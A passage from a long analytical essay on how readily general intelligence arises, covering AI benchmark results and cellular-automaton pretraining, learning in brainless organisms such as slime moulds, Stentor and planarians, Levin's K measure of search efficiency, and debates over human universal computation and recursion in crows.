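Some of the improvement may be limited to familiar kinds of puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor,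 Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Even so, these systems learn to reach new goals in environments they haven't seen before. It would be hard to deny that they have some degree of general intelligence without changing the definition.

### Learning from cellular automata

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could become more capable by learning from something with no intelligence behind it. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, each to predict the patterns of a different elementary cellular automaton. They then froze the middle of each network and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks.

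In the reasoning tasks, coloured shapes changed according to a rule, and the model had to continue the sequence. In the easy version only the colours changed, while in the hard one the shapes also turned and moved. Other tasks were to predict strong players' chess moves and to find the best moves in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Zhang and colleagues compared performance with the complexity of the automaton's patterns, which they measured by how hard the patterns were to compress:

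| Task | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | 0.73 |
| Nim | 0.63 |
| Chess | 0.44 |
| Hard reasoning | 0.39 |

Models trained on more complex automata generally did better, but those trained on some chaotic rules, including Rule 150, did poorly on the harder tasks. When the researchers shuffled the order of the automaton's steps, models took much longer to learn the easy task, so the models trained on unshuffled steps had learned something from how the patterns changed. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity".

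The results don't support so strong a claim. For most tasks, the experiment compared how quickly models learned, and on Nim most models never got above 20% accuracy. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the hard task. The chess training also used games between strong human players. The experiment also doesn't show that universality makes an automaton a better source of training data, since complexity and universality are different properties.

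*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the automaton with random computations in general. These give a model more structure to learn than random letters would, for the same reason that programs written by coin toss tend to produce simple outputs.

Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple kinds of data better than chance, and larger models did better. But on some of them it did worse than a simple method that counts which characters tend to follow which.

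The gains carry over to ordinary language models, but they are modest. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated patterns on a 12-by-12 grid, using a small random neural network as the rule for each pattern. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before starting on text. Models with 1.6 and 3 billion weights then reached a 4–6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and learned up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns helped more than extra text did, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. A likely reason is that each pattern follows a new hidden rule, which the model has to infer from what it has seen so far.

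Accuracy on a test of school mathematics, though, rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. The largest model still needed 98 billion tokens of text, so the automata supplied less than 0.2% of its training data.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested several kinds of artificial data, mainly sequences of interleaved brackets, on models with up to 7 billion weights. The benefit persisted, and at 3 billion weights it reduced later training by at least 21 billion tokens. The benefit came from practice at retrieving information from much earlier in a sequence, and it nearly vanished when the later training data contained no web text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) likewise concludes that such training usually makes learning more efficient. Nobody has yet trained a broadly capable language model on automata alone.

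### What the systems inherit from people

This progress could mean that intelligence is easy to produce. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. If a simple learning rule and enough computation lead to general intelligence, premise 5 looks much more plausible.

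The main objection is that trained networks owe a great deal to people. The text they learn from records what billions of people have learned and how they reason. Engineers also chose the networks' designs, discarded the many that failed, and still choose which skills to reward. If this is right, language models show that intelligence is easy to copy once it exists, which is little evidence of how easily it originates.

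Copying can't be the whole explanation, because some systems learn without human examples. In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi and go. It started with random moves, played against itself, and within 24 hours was beating leading programs at all three games. AlphaZero trained separately for each game. AdA, which DeepMind announced in 2023, was more general. It learned by trial and error on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, and could then adapt to new tasks there about as quickly as people could.

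People shaped both systems. They wrote AlphaZero's learning method and defined what counted as winning. They also built AdA's world and had AdA practise on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. As in Avida, a good series of tasks may account for much of AdA's success.

Some researchers, including Sutton himself, deny that language models will lead to general intelligence. Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals and learns from what happens when it acts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as the largest language models get from text.

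Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the stronger versions of this view, because the model explored unfamiliar games and planned its moves in them. LeCun could still be right about the physical world, which is very different from those games. But both men expect some other kind of trained network to succeed. They disagree with the rest of the field about which data and training methods will work, and that disagreement gives little reason to think that directed search can't find a mind.

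The inheritance objection doesn't show that these systems lack intelligence either, since people also depend on parents and teachers. The objection matters because premise 5 is about how minds arise in universal systems generally, and most of those systems have no teachers.

A world without people has no text, but it has plenty of light, sound and movement to learn from. It has no learner at first, and even a simple one takes some specifying. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's minGPT, a teaching version of a transformer, defines the network in about 300 lines of code. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly 96,000 bits, which is tiny compared with the billions of weights that training can fill in but hundreds of times longer than the 266-bit limit for blind chance. Trained networks are good evidence that a capable learner can acquire broad abilities without anyone programming them one by one.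 They are much weaker evidence of how often nature produces such a learner, because people have supplied it in every case so far.

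## Learning and problem-solving in organisms without brains

Many organisms that learn have no brain. *Basal cognition* is the research programme that studies learning, memory and decisions in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin brought much of the work together in two journal issues in 2021. Lyon's definition of cognition does not require neurons. It covers the mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with its surroundings, to value some features of them over others, and to interact with them so as to survive, grow and reproduce.

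Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, goes further in a framework he calls "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere". He treats a state as a system's goal if the system returns to it by different means when something blocks the usual route. That route can run through physical space, but a cell can also move through possible patterns of gene activity, and a regenerating limb through possible shapes. Levin judges how intelligent a system is by the most effective way to change its behaviour, which ranges from rebuilding a clock to resetting a thermostat, training a dog and persuading a person.

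Levin also compares systems by their *cognitive light cones*. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines a system's light cone as the scale of the goal it can reliably achieve despite obstacles and disturbances to its own parts. A bacterium looks for food nearby over the next few minutes. The cells in a salamander's stump rebuild a whole leg over several weeks, which none of them could do alone. A person can spend decades building a cathedral.

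### Slime moulds in mazes and on bridges

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres as a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a small maze and then put food at two points. Within hours it had withdrawn from the dead ends and left a thick tube along a short route between the food sources. It reliably chose the shorter of two branches when one was about a fifth shorter, but chose almost at random when they were nearly equal. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker while the others wither, so the cell can find a short route without any part of it storing a map of the maze.

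Slime moulds can also learn. In 2016 Audrey Dussutour's group in Toulouse made them cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid but which was harmless at that dose. The slime moulds on these bridges hesitated at first, but after five days they crossed as quickly as those that had only met plain bridges. Those trained on quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so they hadn't simply lost their sense of taste. After two days without the substance, they hesitated at it again.

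This is *habituation*, the weakening of a response to a harmless, repeated stimulus. Dussutour's group later repeated the experiment with salt and found that slime moulds could pass the habituation on. An untrained slime mould that was fused with a trained one for three hours crossed salted bridges readily, even after the two separated, but one hour of contact wasn't enough.

### What a single Stentor cell can do

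*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in a pond and filters food from the water. In the early 20th century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings released an irritating powder around one species, *Stentor roeselii*. Live Science's *This Brainless, Single-Celled Blob Can Make Complex 'Decisions'* recounts that the cell first bent away from the powder and, if that failed, reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water. If the irritation continued, the cell contracted, and eventually it let go and swam off.

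A 1967 attempt to repeat this failed, but it used a different species. In 2019 Jeremy Gunawardena's laboratory at Harvard tested *S. roeselii* again, with plastic beads as the irritant, and found the same general order of responses, though individual cells varied. Whether a contracted cell contracted again or let go appeared to be random, with about even odds. This sequence comes closer to reaching a goal by varied means than anything the slime moulds did on their bridges, because the cell changes its method when the last one hasn't worked.

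The single-celled *Stentor coeruleus* contracts when something taps its dish, but stops reacting if the taps continue. It can't feed while contracted, so ignoring harmless taps is useful. Fatigue can't explain the change, because a cell that ignores weak taps still contracts in response to a strong one or to light.

After a rest, *Stentor* habituates faster the second time. This could mean that it has a longer-lasting memory, or only that it hadn't fully recovered from the first round. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* tested these explanations by recording 144,000 responses from 1,200 cells, each given 60 taps, a rest of one to five hours, and 60 more taps. If incomplete recovery were the whole explanation, cells with the same chance of contracting, such as 50%, would habituate from that point at the same speed in both rounds. The speeds differed, which suggests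 a second memory that outlasts the first. One of the paper's reviewers, whose own laboratory had also seen faster relearning, had suspected incomplete recovery but found the new evidence against it very strong. Several teams have now observed both habituation and faster relearning in this species, making them among the best-replicated findings in the field.

Biologists have begun to explain how the single-celled *Stentor* learns. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that it uses molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But according to *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), drugs that block protein production speed up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effects in animals.

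Habituation alone is weak evidence of problem-solving, though, because lifeless materials may also habituate. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites work on habituation in nickel oxide and in memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past current. Habituation in a cell shows that the cell stores something about its past, but we need other evidence, such as the avoidance sequence, to show that it solves problems.

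### Can single cells learn by association?

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food. Learning to link two stimuli in this way is called *associative learning*, and researchers have argued for a century about whether single cells can do it. In a 2021 review, Loy and colleagues concluded that the evidence from single-celled organisms has clear limitations and that other researchers have failed to replicate some of it.

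Much of the difficulty in showing that an organism has learned an association comes from *sensitisation*. After a few electric shocks, an organism may react more strongly to everything, including the signal that came before the shocks, without having linked the signal to the shocks. Researchers can check for this by giving a second group the same signals and shocks at unrelated times.

Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, included a control group of this sort. *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond organism, jerks backwards when shocked. When a vibration regularly came just before the shock, the cells increasingly jerked at the vibration, while cells that received the two separately showed no sustained increase. However, *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says sensitisation could still explain a vibration-and-shock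 experiment on the same species. Other results are also mixed. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes conditioning that lasted at least 24 hours, but also experiments with shock or heat that found no association. *Learning in a simple biological system* mentions early reports that *Tetrahymena*, a relative of *Paramecium*, could learn to avoid light, and a later study that couldn't reproduce them.

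In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber tried to train *Paramecium* with food instead of shocks. She repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of the cells, and later found that they gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues argue in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that biologists dismissed her work too quickly. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*, Gershman says that the criticism stuck because people already assumed that single cells couldn't learn. He may be right about the history, but that doesn't show that Gelber's cells learned.

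There is more data on amoebae, which normally crawl towards the negative electrode in an electric field. Ildefonso De la Fuente's group in Spain put an attractive chemical at the positive electrode while the field was on, and afterwards many of the cells crawled that way in response to the field alone. *Cell Motility and Cancer* reports that more than 700 cells from two species were tracked. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison between species, but De la Fuente co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication.

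The newest claim comes from a 2026 preprint by Gershman's laboratory. The researchers gave *Stentor* a weak tap, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap over the first ten pairs, then less likely as they habituated. According to Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, the rise didn't occur when the weak tap came alone. That comparison doesn't exclude sensitisation, since the strong taps might have made the cells more likely to contract at any tap. In Refractor, Gershman says more cautiously that the findings suggest single cells "can implement non-trivial learning algorithms".

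Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Loy and colleagues that such experiments are hard and that recognising unfamiliar intelligence is partly an "IQ test for the observer". They also quote the biologist Lars Chittka, who sees no sharp boundary between habituation and more advanced learning. The remark about observers is weak evidence, because an experiment can also fail because the organism hasn't learned anything. A better defence is that results vary even in animals with neurons. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) exposed hungry nematode worms to an odour, and the worms later avoided it in some trials and sought it out even more in others. Failed replications therefore don't prove that single cells can't learn associations, but the evidence for habituation is currently much stronger.

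### Memory in kidney cells and simulated genes

Students remember more when they spread study over several sessions than when they cram. In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University looked for this effect in two lines of human cells, one from kidney and one from a nerve tumour, neither made up of mature neurons. They had altered the cells to make a glowing protein whenever a genetic switch involved in memory was on. Some cells received a chemical signal in four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, and others received it in a single twelve-minute pulse. The total exposure was the same, but the spaced pulses produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow. Blocking either of two molecules that neurons use to form memories removed the difference.

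The cells had no task to perform, so this is memory without problem-solving. Simulated gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, also show memory without problem-solving. Levin's group treats one gene as Pavlov's bell, a second as the food and a third as the salivation response. At first, activating the bell gene has no effect on the response gene. The researchers then activate the bell and food genes together, after which the bell gene alone sets off the response. The training stores this memory by pushing the network into a different stable pattern of activity, without changing the connections between genes.

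These are models, and a living cell might behave differently. But like the minimal genetic circuits in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, they show how little machinery learning requires. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that because chemical reactions are Turing universal, they can in principle imitate any neural network, so learning need not be confined to brains. That is correct, but the conclusion doesn't depend on universality, since a handful of interacting genes can learn.

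### Planarians in barium

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a missing head. In 2019 Levin's laboratory put *Dugesia japonica* planarians in water containing barium chloride, which blocks channels that cells use to control their electrical state. Within 72 hours about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that could withstand the barium. After 30 days in fresh water they had lost this tolerance, and a second dose destroyed their heads within 24 hours, so the change wasn't a permanent mutation.

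The researchers compared gene activity in the new heads and ordinary ones. Activity differed in only 1.98% of the 138,026 sequences, or about 2,700, including some that control the flow of charged particles into and out of cells. When the researchers blocked one type of channel that the adapted heads had begun to make, the worms lost their resistance.

Planarians presumably don't meet barium at this concentration in the wild. If their ancestors didn't either, the worms can't have evolved a response specific to barium, which makes this an impressive example of problem-solving without much help from a brain. The worms have a small brain, but the barium destroys it along with the head. They could, however, have evolved a general response to disturbed electrical balance that happens to work for barium.

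### Intelligence as search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin want a single measure that applies to all these cases. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that physics forbids, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system can look. Within that *problem space*, they compare the organism with a blind search that moves at random:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the organism's search)

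An organism with a K of 0 does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient. For example, the device that finds a number between 1 and 1,000 by repeated halving needs about nine guesses on average. Random guessing needs 1,000, so the device has a K of about 2.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first biological example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that follows a chemical signal. Suppose it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Wandering amoebae spread out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. A blind search over a distance L takes roughly L²/D, which here is 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the time for an amoeba following the signal at 100 seconds. The blind search therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, and K, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 2.18 to 2.30.

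They point out that another standard formula, L²/2D, would lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The 100 seconds also looks too short, since *Dictyostelium* usually crawls at around 10 micrometres a minute and would need about ten minutes. Using that time lowers K to about 1.5. The amoeba still does at least 25 times better than chance, so the qualitative result holds.

For the planarians, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that surviving barium requires changing exactly the right ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. A worm fragment has roughly 100,000 stem cells, and each could try one combination every 30 hours or so. Trying them all would take 5.6 × 10^22 rounds, or about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, which is faster by a factor of about 2 × 10^21, so K is about 21.

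Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, but almost all of it comes from the number ten, which they assumed. Repeating their calculation with other numbers gives very different results:

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 |

If two genes were enough, the worms would hardly have done better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that a partly correct one doesn't help. If a million combinations worked, K would fall by about 6. Partial success made a great difference in Avida, the digital evolution experiment, and could easily do the same for a worm's cells.

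### A ball rolling down a bowl

A ball rolls along one line from the rim of a bowl to the bottom. If the line is divided into N positions and friction keeps the ball from overshooting, the ball reaches the bottom in N steps. A random walk that starts at the rim and turns back whenever it returns there takes N² steps on average. That is N times as many, so with 1,000 positions the ball has a K of 3, which is higher than the amoeba's. With a million positions, the same ball in the same bowl has a K of 6.

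The formula doesn't specify which causes belong to the problem and which to the solver. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the random walk to obey the same physical constraints as the organism. A defender could say that comparing the ball with an unrestricted random walk breaks this rule, because a ball released at rest can't roll uphill. If we forbid uphill moves, the random walk also goes straight down, and K is 0. But someone could treat an amoeba's chemistry as a constraint in the same way. Given its receptors and the signal around it, the amoeba can't help moving mostly towards the source, so its K would also fall to nearly 0.

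Chis-Ciure and Levin accept part of this. They write that specifying the blind search "is itself an inference problem", and give the example of a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses. The random walk could search over synapse strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would add a different constant to K. They reply that researchers who use K have to state these choices openly. That helps when two systems face the same problem, such as normal amoebae and mutants without the receptor, but not when we compare an amoeba with a worm, because the constants could easily be larger than the difference we want to measure.

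Their definition of intelligence requires reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles, which is a better way to separate the amoeba from the ball. A ridge in the bowl would stop the ball, but in 2020 Luke Tweedy, Robert Insall and colleagues showed that *Dictyostelium* cells can find their way through small mazes by breaking down the attractant around them. The attractant soon runs out in a dead end but keeps arriving along an open path, so the cells can often tell the two apart before reaching the end. K measures speed on one problem, while a series of blocked paths would measure the flexibility that James and Levin have in mind.

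K also doesn't measure whether an organism found a solution or inherited it. If planarians have an ancient, all-purpose response to electrical disturbance, natural selection did most of the searching long ago, and the 37 days don't include that search. Such a worm would count as much less intelligent under Chollet's definition, which discounts built-in knowledge.

### Mistakes and family trees

The philosopher Fred Adams objects to the vocabulary of basal cognition, arguing that researchers stretch words such as "memory" and "decision" until they no longer refer to cognition. In his view, real cognition requires representations, which are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong, as when a person believes that a stick is a snake. A chemical level inside a bacterium may rise and fall in ways that help it without being a belief about anything.

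Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another planarian experiment. Levin's group briefly exposed worms to a drug that altered the pattern of voltages across their bodies. Each worm still had one head and looked normal, but when the researchers cut the worms up, the middle pieces grew two heads, and did so again after later cuts. The pattern therefore stored how many heads to grow after an injury, which could differ from how many the worm had at the time. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a representation of something that isn't the case, and add that such patterns can also be misread during development.

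The experiment is good evidence of a memory that researchers can rewrite. It is less convincing as an answer to Adams, because a thermostat set to 25 degrees in a cold room also stores something that differs from present conditions. An unmet target isn't false in the way a belief can be. Still, Adams's objection is to calling these abilities cognition. Problem-solving doesn't require beliefs, so he could accept every experiment described here and agree that the organisms solve problems.

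Another philosopher, Carrie Figdor, objects that the programme applies the same mental terms to bacteria, worms and people without regard to their ancestry or the mechanisms involved, which she calls "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists identify traits partly by their evolutionary history, so they don't treat a bat's wing and a fly's wing as the same trait just because both animals fly.

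Levin's side replies that saying a system has a goal is a claim about which tools help us predict and control it, and that experiments can show whether those tools work. It also replies that K ties each claim to physical quantities, such as the energy a cell uses. The first reply is reasonable for an engineer, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that K will measure how intelligent an organism really is. The second is less persuasive because K depends heavily on the choice of problem space.

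Figdor's point matters for rarity. If *Stentor* and neurons learn with similar molecules because both inherited them from a common ancestor, their learning may have evolved only once and then spread. Learning would then be common today even if it had been hard to evolve.

### Common, but narrow

Even on a cautious reading, memory and simple problem-solving extend far beyond animals with brains. Slime moulds and amoebae are related, but *Stentor* belongs to a distant branch of life, and Georgia Tech's 2026 *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports that bacteria can store memories across generations. Most living things are single cells, so if these abilities are typical of single cells, most living things can solve problems, unlike storms and rolling balls.

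These organisms solve only a small range of problems, however, and none has shown the breadth that general intelligence requires. A slime mould can find food, avoid bitter substances and later stop avoiding them, but nobody has taught one a task unrelated to its usual needs. *Stentor roeselii* has about four responses to an irritant and tries them in roughly the same order each time. Planarians in barium came closest to coping with something unfamiliar, but they did so by regrowing a head, which planarians do anyway.

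## Whether humans are the only species with universal computation

Unlike slime moulds, people can learn chess, knitting and tax law, none of which their ancestors needed. Some writers attribute this difference to universal computation, which they think only humans have, whereas Wolfram finds it throughout nature.

### Casares's argument

Casares (2017), in *On Turing Completeness, or Why We Are So Many*, asks why there are billions of people, when early humans and their relatives probably numbered between 10,000 and 100,000 for most of their history. His answer rests on four premises:

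1. Evolution favours animals that can solve more problems.
2. Computing is a way of solving problems, and a Turing complete brain can run any method of solution that a computer can.
3. Software is much cheaper than hardware, so thinking of a new method costs far less than evolving one.
4. Humans are Turing complete, and no other species is.

Brains use a lot of energy, so Premise 1 is plausible if we add "sometimes", as Casares does elsewhere in the paper. Premise 3 depends on how many problems an animal faces. Suppose a brain circuit for one task uses 10 units of energy, a universal circuit uses 100, and each program for it uses 1. For five tasks, separate circuits use 50 units, while the universal circuit and its programs use 105. For twenty tasks, the totals are 200 and 120. Casares assumes that insects face too few problems for a universal circuit to save energy and that apes face enough.

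Casares also defends premise 3 with Einstein's equation E = mc², on the grounds that software is energy and hardware is matter. This doesn't work, because brains don't convert matter into energy in the way the equation describes, and Casares notes that building a computer only requires rearranging matter. A better reason is that a useful mutation takes generations to spread, while a person can try a new method in an afternoon.

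Casares proposes a direct test for the first half of premise 4. If we give someone the rule table of any Turing machine, she can carry it out, "save for time or tape limitations and slips". The second half is weaker, because Casares infers that other species aren't Turing complete from the fact that none is nearly as creative as we are, but he also uses Turing completeness to explain our creativity. A new laptop is Turing complete but doesn't invent anything, so creativity must require something else too.

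Casares's figures make the rarity of universality puzzling. The Intel 4004, a universal processor from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, while a chimpanzee's brain has about 30 billion neurons. If a neuron can do at least as much as a transistor, universality needs less than a ten-millionth of that brain. He argues that universality also requires language, which is useful only to animals that cooperate. Honeybees cooperate but are too simple, and chimpanzees don't cooperate enough. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to test with humans as the only example.

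### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reached a related view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He describes a *jump to universality*, in which small improvements to a system suddenly give it an unlimited range. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole number. His other examples include alphabets, the genetic code and programmable computers.

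Deutsch thinks that people made a jump of this kind and became *universal explainers*, able to create explanations for anything that can be explained. Other animals, in his view, inherit their knowledge or copy behaviour without understanding why it works. He also argues that no being could be a better kind of explainer than we are. We could use computers to match a being with more speed or memory. Any other advantage would mean that we could never explain part of the world, and he considers that idea no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

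A universal explainer needs more than Turing completeness. A Turing complete machine runs whatever program it receives, but an explainer must also come up with new ideas, criticise them and recognise a good one. Deutsch believes the right program would turn an ordinary computer into a universal explainer, but in 2011 he thought nobody knew how to write it.

His claim is also harder to establish. Turing completeness has an exact definition, so mathematicians can prove that a system has it, but nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove that people can find every one. The argument about speed and memory also does not account for the difficulty of searching. An explanation might be short enough for anyone to understand, but there might be so many other candidates that neither people nor their computers would ever find it.

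### Loading a new program

Wolfram's claim is about what a physical system could compute under some encoding and from a suitable starting state, while Casares and Deutsch are concerned with what an animal can learn from others or work out for itself, so the contradiction between them is only apparent.

| System | How to give it a new program | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Rearrange the air | No |
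| Rule 110 | Choose a different starting row | Yes, by a general recipe |
| Crow | Rewire its neurons, or train it | Training works for some tasks |
| Laptop | Copy a file | Yes |
| Person | Explain the rules | Yes |

A crow's neurons could probably form a universal computer if someone wired them the right way. So Wolfram could be right that the material is capable of universal computation, and Casares could also be right that no living crow can learn to run an arbitrary program.

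An animal may, however, be able to run *one* universal program. Neary and Woods's machine with 15 states and two symbols has only 30 entries in its rule table. Each entry takes at most six two-way choices: one for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move, and four for the next state. A trainer could assign each choice a picture that calls for a peck on the left or the right, using at most 180 pictures. In 2006 Joël Fagot and Robert Cook reported that pigeons could memorise the correct responses to at least 800 pictures. If an apparatus kept track of the state and handled the tape, the bird and apparatus together would be universal.

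Nobody has tried this, and as with Gemini's version of the same machine, a printed table could replace the pigeon. So the ability to execute a universal machine's rules can't be what makes people special. People can also follow an unfamiliar table after a few minutes' explanation, and write new tables for their own purposes.

### The recursion hypothesis

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested a narrower difference, that *recursion* might be the only part of the human language faculty that is unique to it. Recursion here means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as in "The mouse the cat chased ran", where the clause "the cat chased" sits inside a sentence about the mouse.

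This ability falls well short of universality. A finite automaton needs only the addition of a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, to match nested pairs of any depth. Casares notes in *Syntax Evolution* (2015) that the grammar of human languages also seems to require less than Turing completeness. He concludes that universality evolved for solving problems in general, with grammar as a step on the way. If he is right, finding recursion in another species would show that the species had taken that step, but not that it was capable of universal computation.

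### Two crows and some brackets

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, tested two carrion crows for recursion. The birds had to peck opening and closing brackets, scattered over a touchscreen, in a particular order. They learned the sequences ABba and ACca, where capital letters stand for opening brackets and small letters for the matching closing ones. They then saw B, b, C and c together for the first time and received a reward whatever order they chose. BCcb or CBbc would be a nested order, BCbc would be crossed, and BbCc would be side by side.

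In a second experiment, the new combination had an outer pair from one training sequence and an inner pair from the other. In a third, the crows learned sequences of three pairs and then saw new combinations of three pairs.

| Experiment | Responses | Nested | Crossed | Side by side | Nested orders expected from random pecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner pairs | 212 | 80 (38%) | 38 | 17 | 8% |
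| One outer and one inner pair | 253 | 184 (73%) | 13 | 8 | 8% |
| Three pairs | 1,343 | 579 (43%) | 14 | 0 | Under 1% |

The remaining responses fit none of these patterns. In the first experiment, the crows did about as well as three- and four-year-old children had in a 2020 study, and better than monkeys, which needed extra training to catch up. Adults in that study chose nested orders 60% to 90% of the time, according to Live Science's *Crows outthink monkeys, can grasp recursive patterns*.

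*Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) describes a simpler explanation, found by Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot. Every closing bracket had a border around it, and the crows had learned never to start with a bordered symbol, so a bird might peck B and then C. The bird would peck c next, because c had always followed C in training. Only b would then be left, because the crows had also learned not to peck a symbol twice. The bird would thus produce the nested sequence BCcb without any grasp of nesting.

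Liao and colleagues reply that this can't explain all the trials with three pairs. Some of these trials combined two pairs that had occupied the same position in training, such as two outer pairs. An outer opening bracket had never come immediately before its closing partner, so the crows had no such link to follow. They still produced nested orders in 31% of the trials that combined pairs from the same position, compared with 65% when each pair came from a different position.

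The success rates alone, including the 31%, are poor evidence of recursion, though, because a bird could get similar ones by remembering only how early or late each bracket came in training. When all three pairs come from different positions, this is enough to produce a nested order every time. When two pairs share a position, the bird has to guess which of the two opening brackets comes first and which of the two closing ones, and half of the four possible results are nested. A bird that made enough other mistakes to score 65% in the first case would score about 32% in the second. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position didn't fit their crows' responses, so this calculation doesn't settle whether the crows used recursion.

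Even a perfect score would not show that crows can do more than a finite automaton, which can handle nesting up to any fixed depth. A better test would train crows on two pairs and check whether they could nest three without further training. Liao and colleagues decided against this because even children find it difficult. Smithsonian Magazine reports that neither the crow study nor the monkey study convinced Chomsky.

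### Poor memory for order

Animals may be hard to instruct because they remember the order of events poorly. Lind and Jon-And argue that an animal remembers events as fading traces, strongest for the most recent event, rather than as an ordered list. They cite a supporting analysis of more than 100 experiments.

In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. A bird that had learned the rule "the first and last sounds are the same" would have accepted ABBA. The finches mostly ignored it and responded to ABAB instead. We would expect this from fading traces, because ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which they had learned to accept.

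Animals can still learn long sequences of actions if each step produces a new situation that prompts the next. But the number of attempts needed to find such a sequence by trial and error grows exponentially with its length. An animal with ten possible actions would need about 1,000 attempts to find a particular sequence of three actions, and about ten billion to find a particular sequence of ten. Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to put together the five basic actions for cracking a nut with stones. A person can learn a longer procedure from a single explanation if she can keep its steps in order.

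### More capacity or a new operation?

Casares believes that universality required specific new devices in the brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans needed the capacity to store more information and pass it faster between systems such as memory, attention and learning, rather than a new kind of mechanism. They object to "silver bullet" theories, which explain human intelligence by a single special adaptation, such as recursion or the ability to reason about other minds. People also excel at mathematics, tool use and much else, and one adaptation is unlikely to explain all of these abilities.

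If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, other animals should succeed at simple versions of tasks thought to be uniquely human and fail as the tasks require more information. One of their examples is a puzzle box that subjects learned to open by watching others. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied solutions with one or two stages, but only children copied the three-stage solution.

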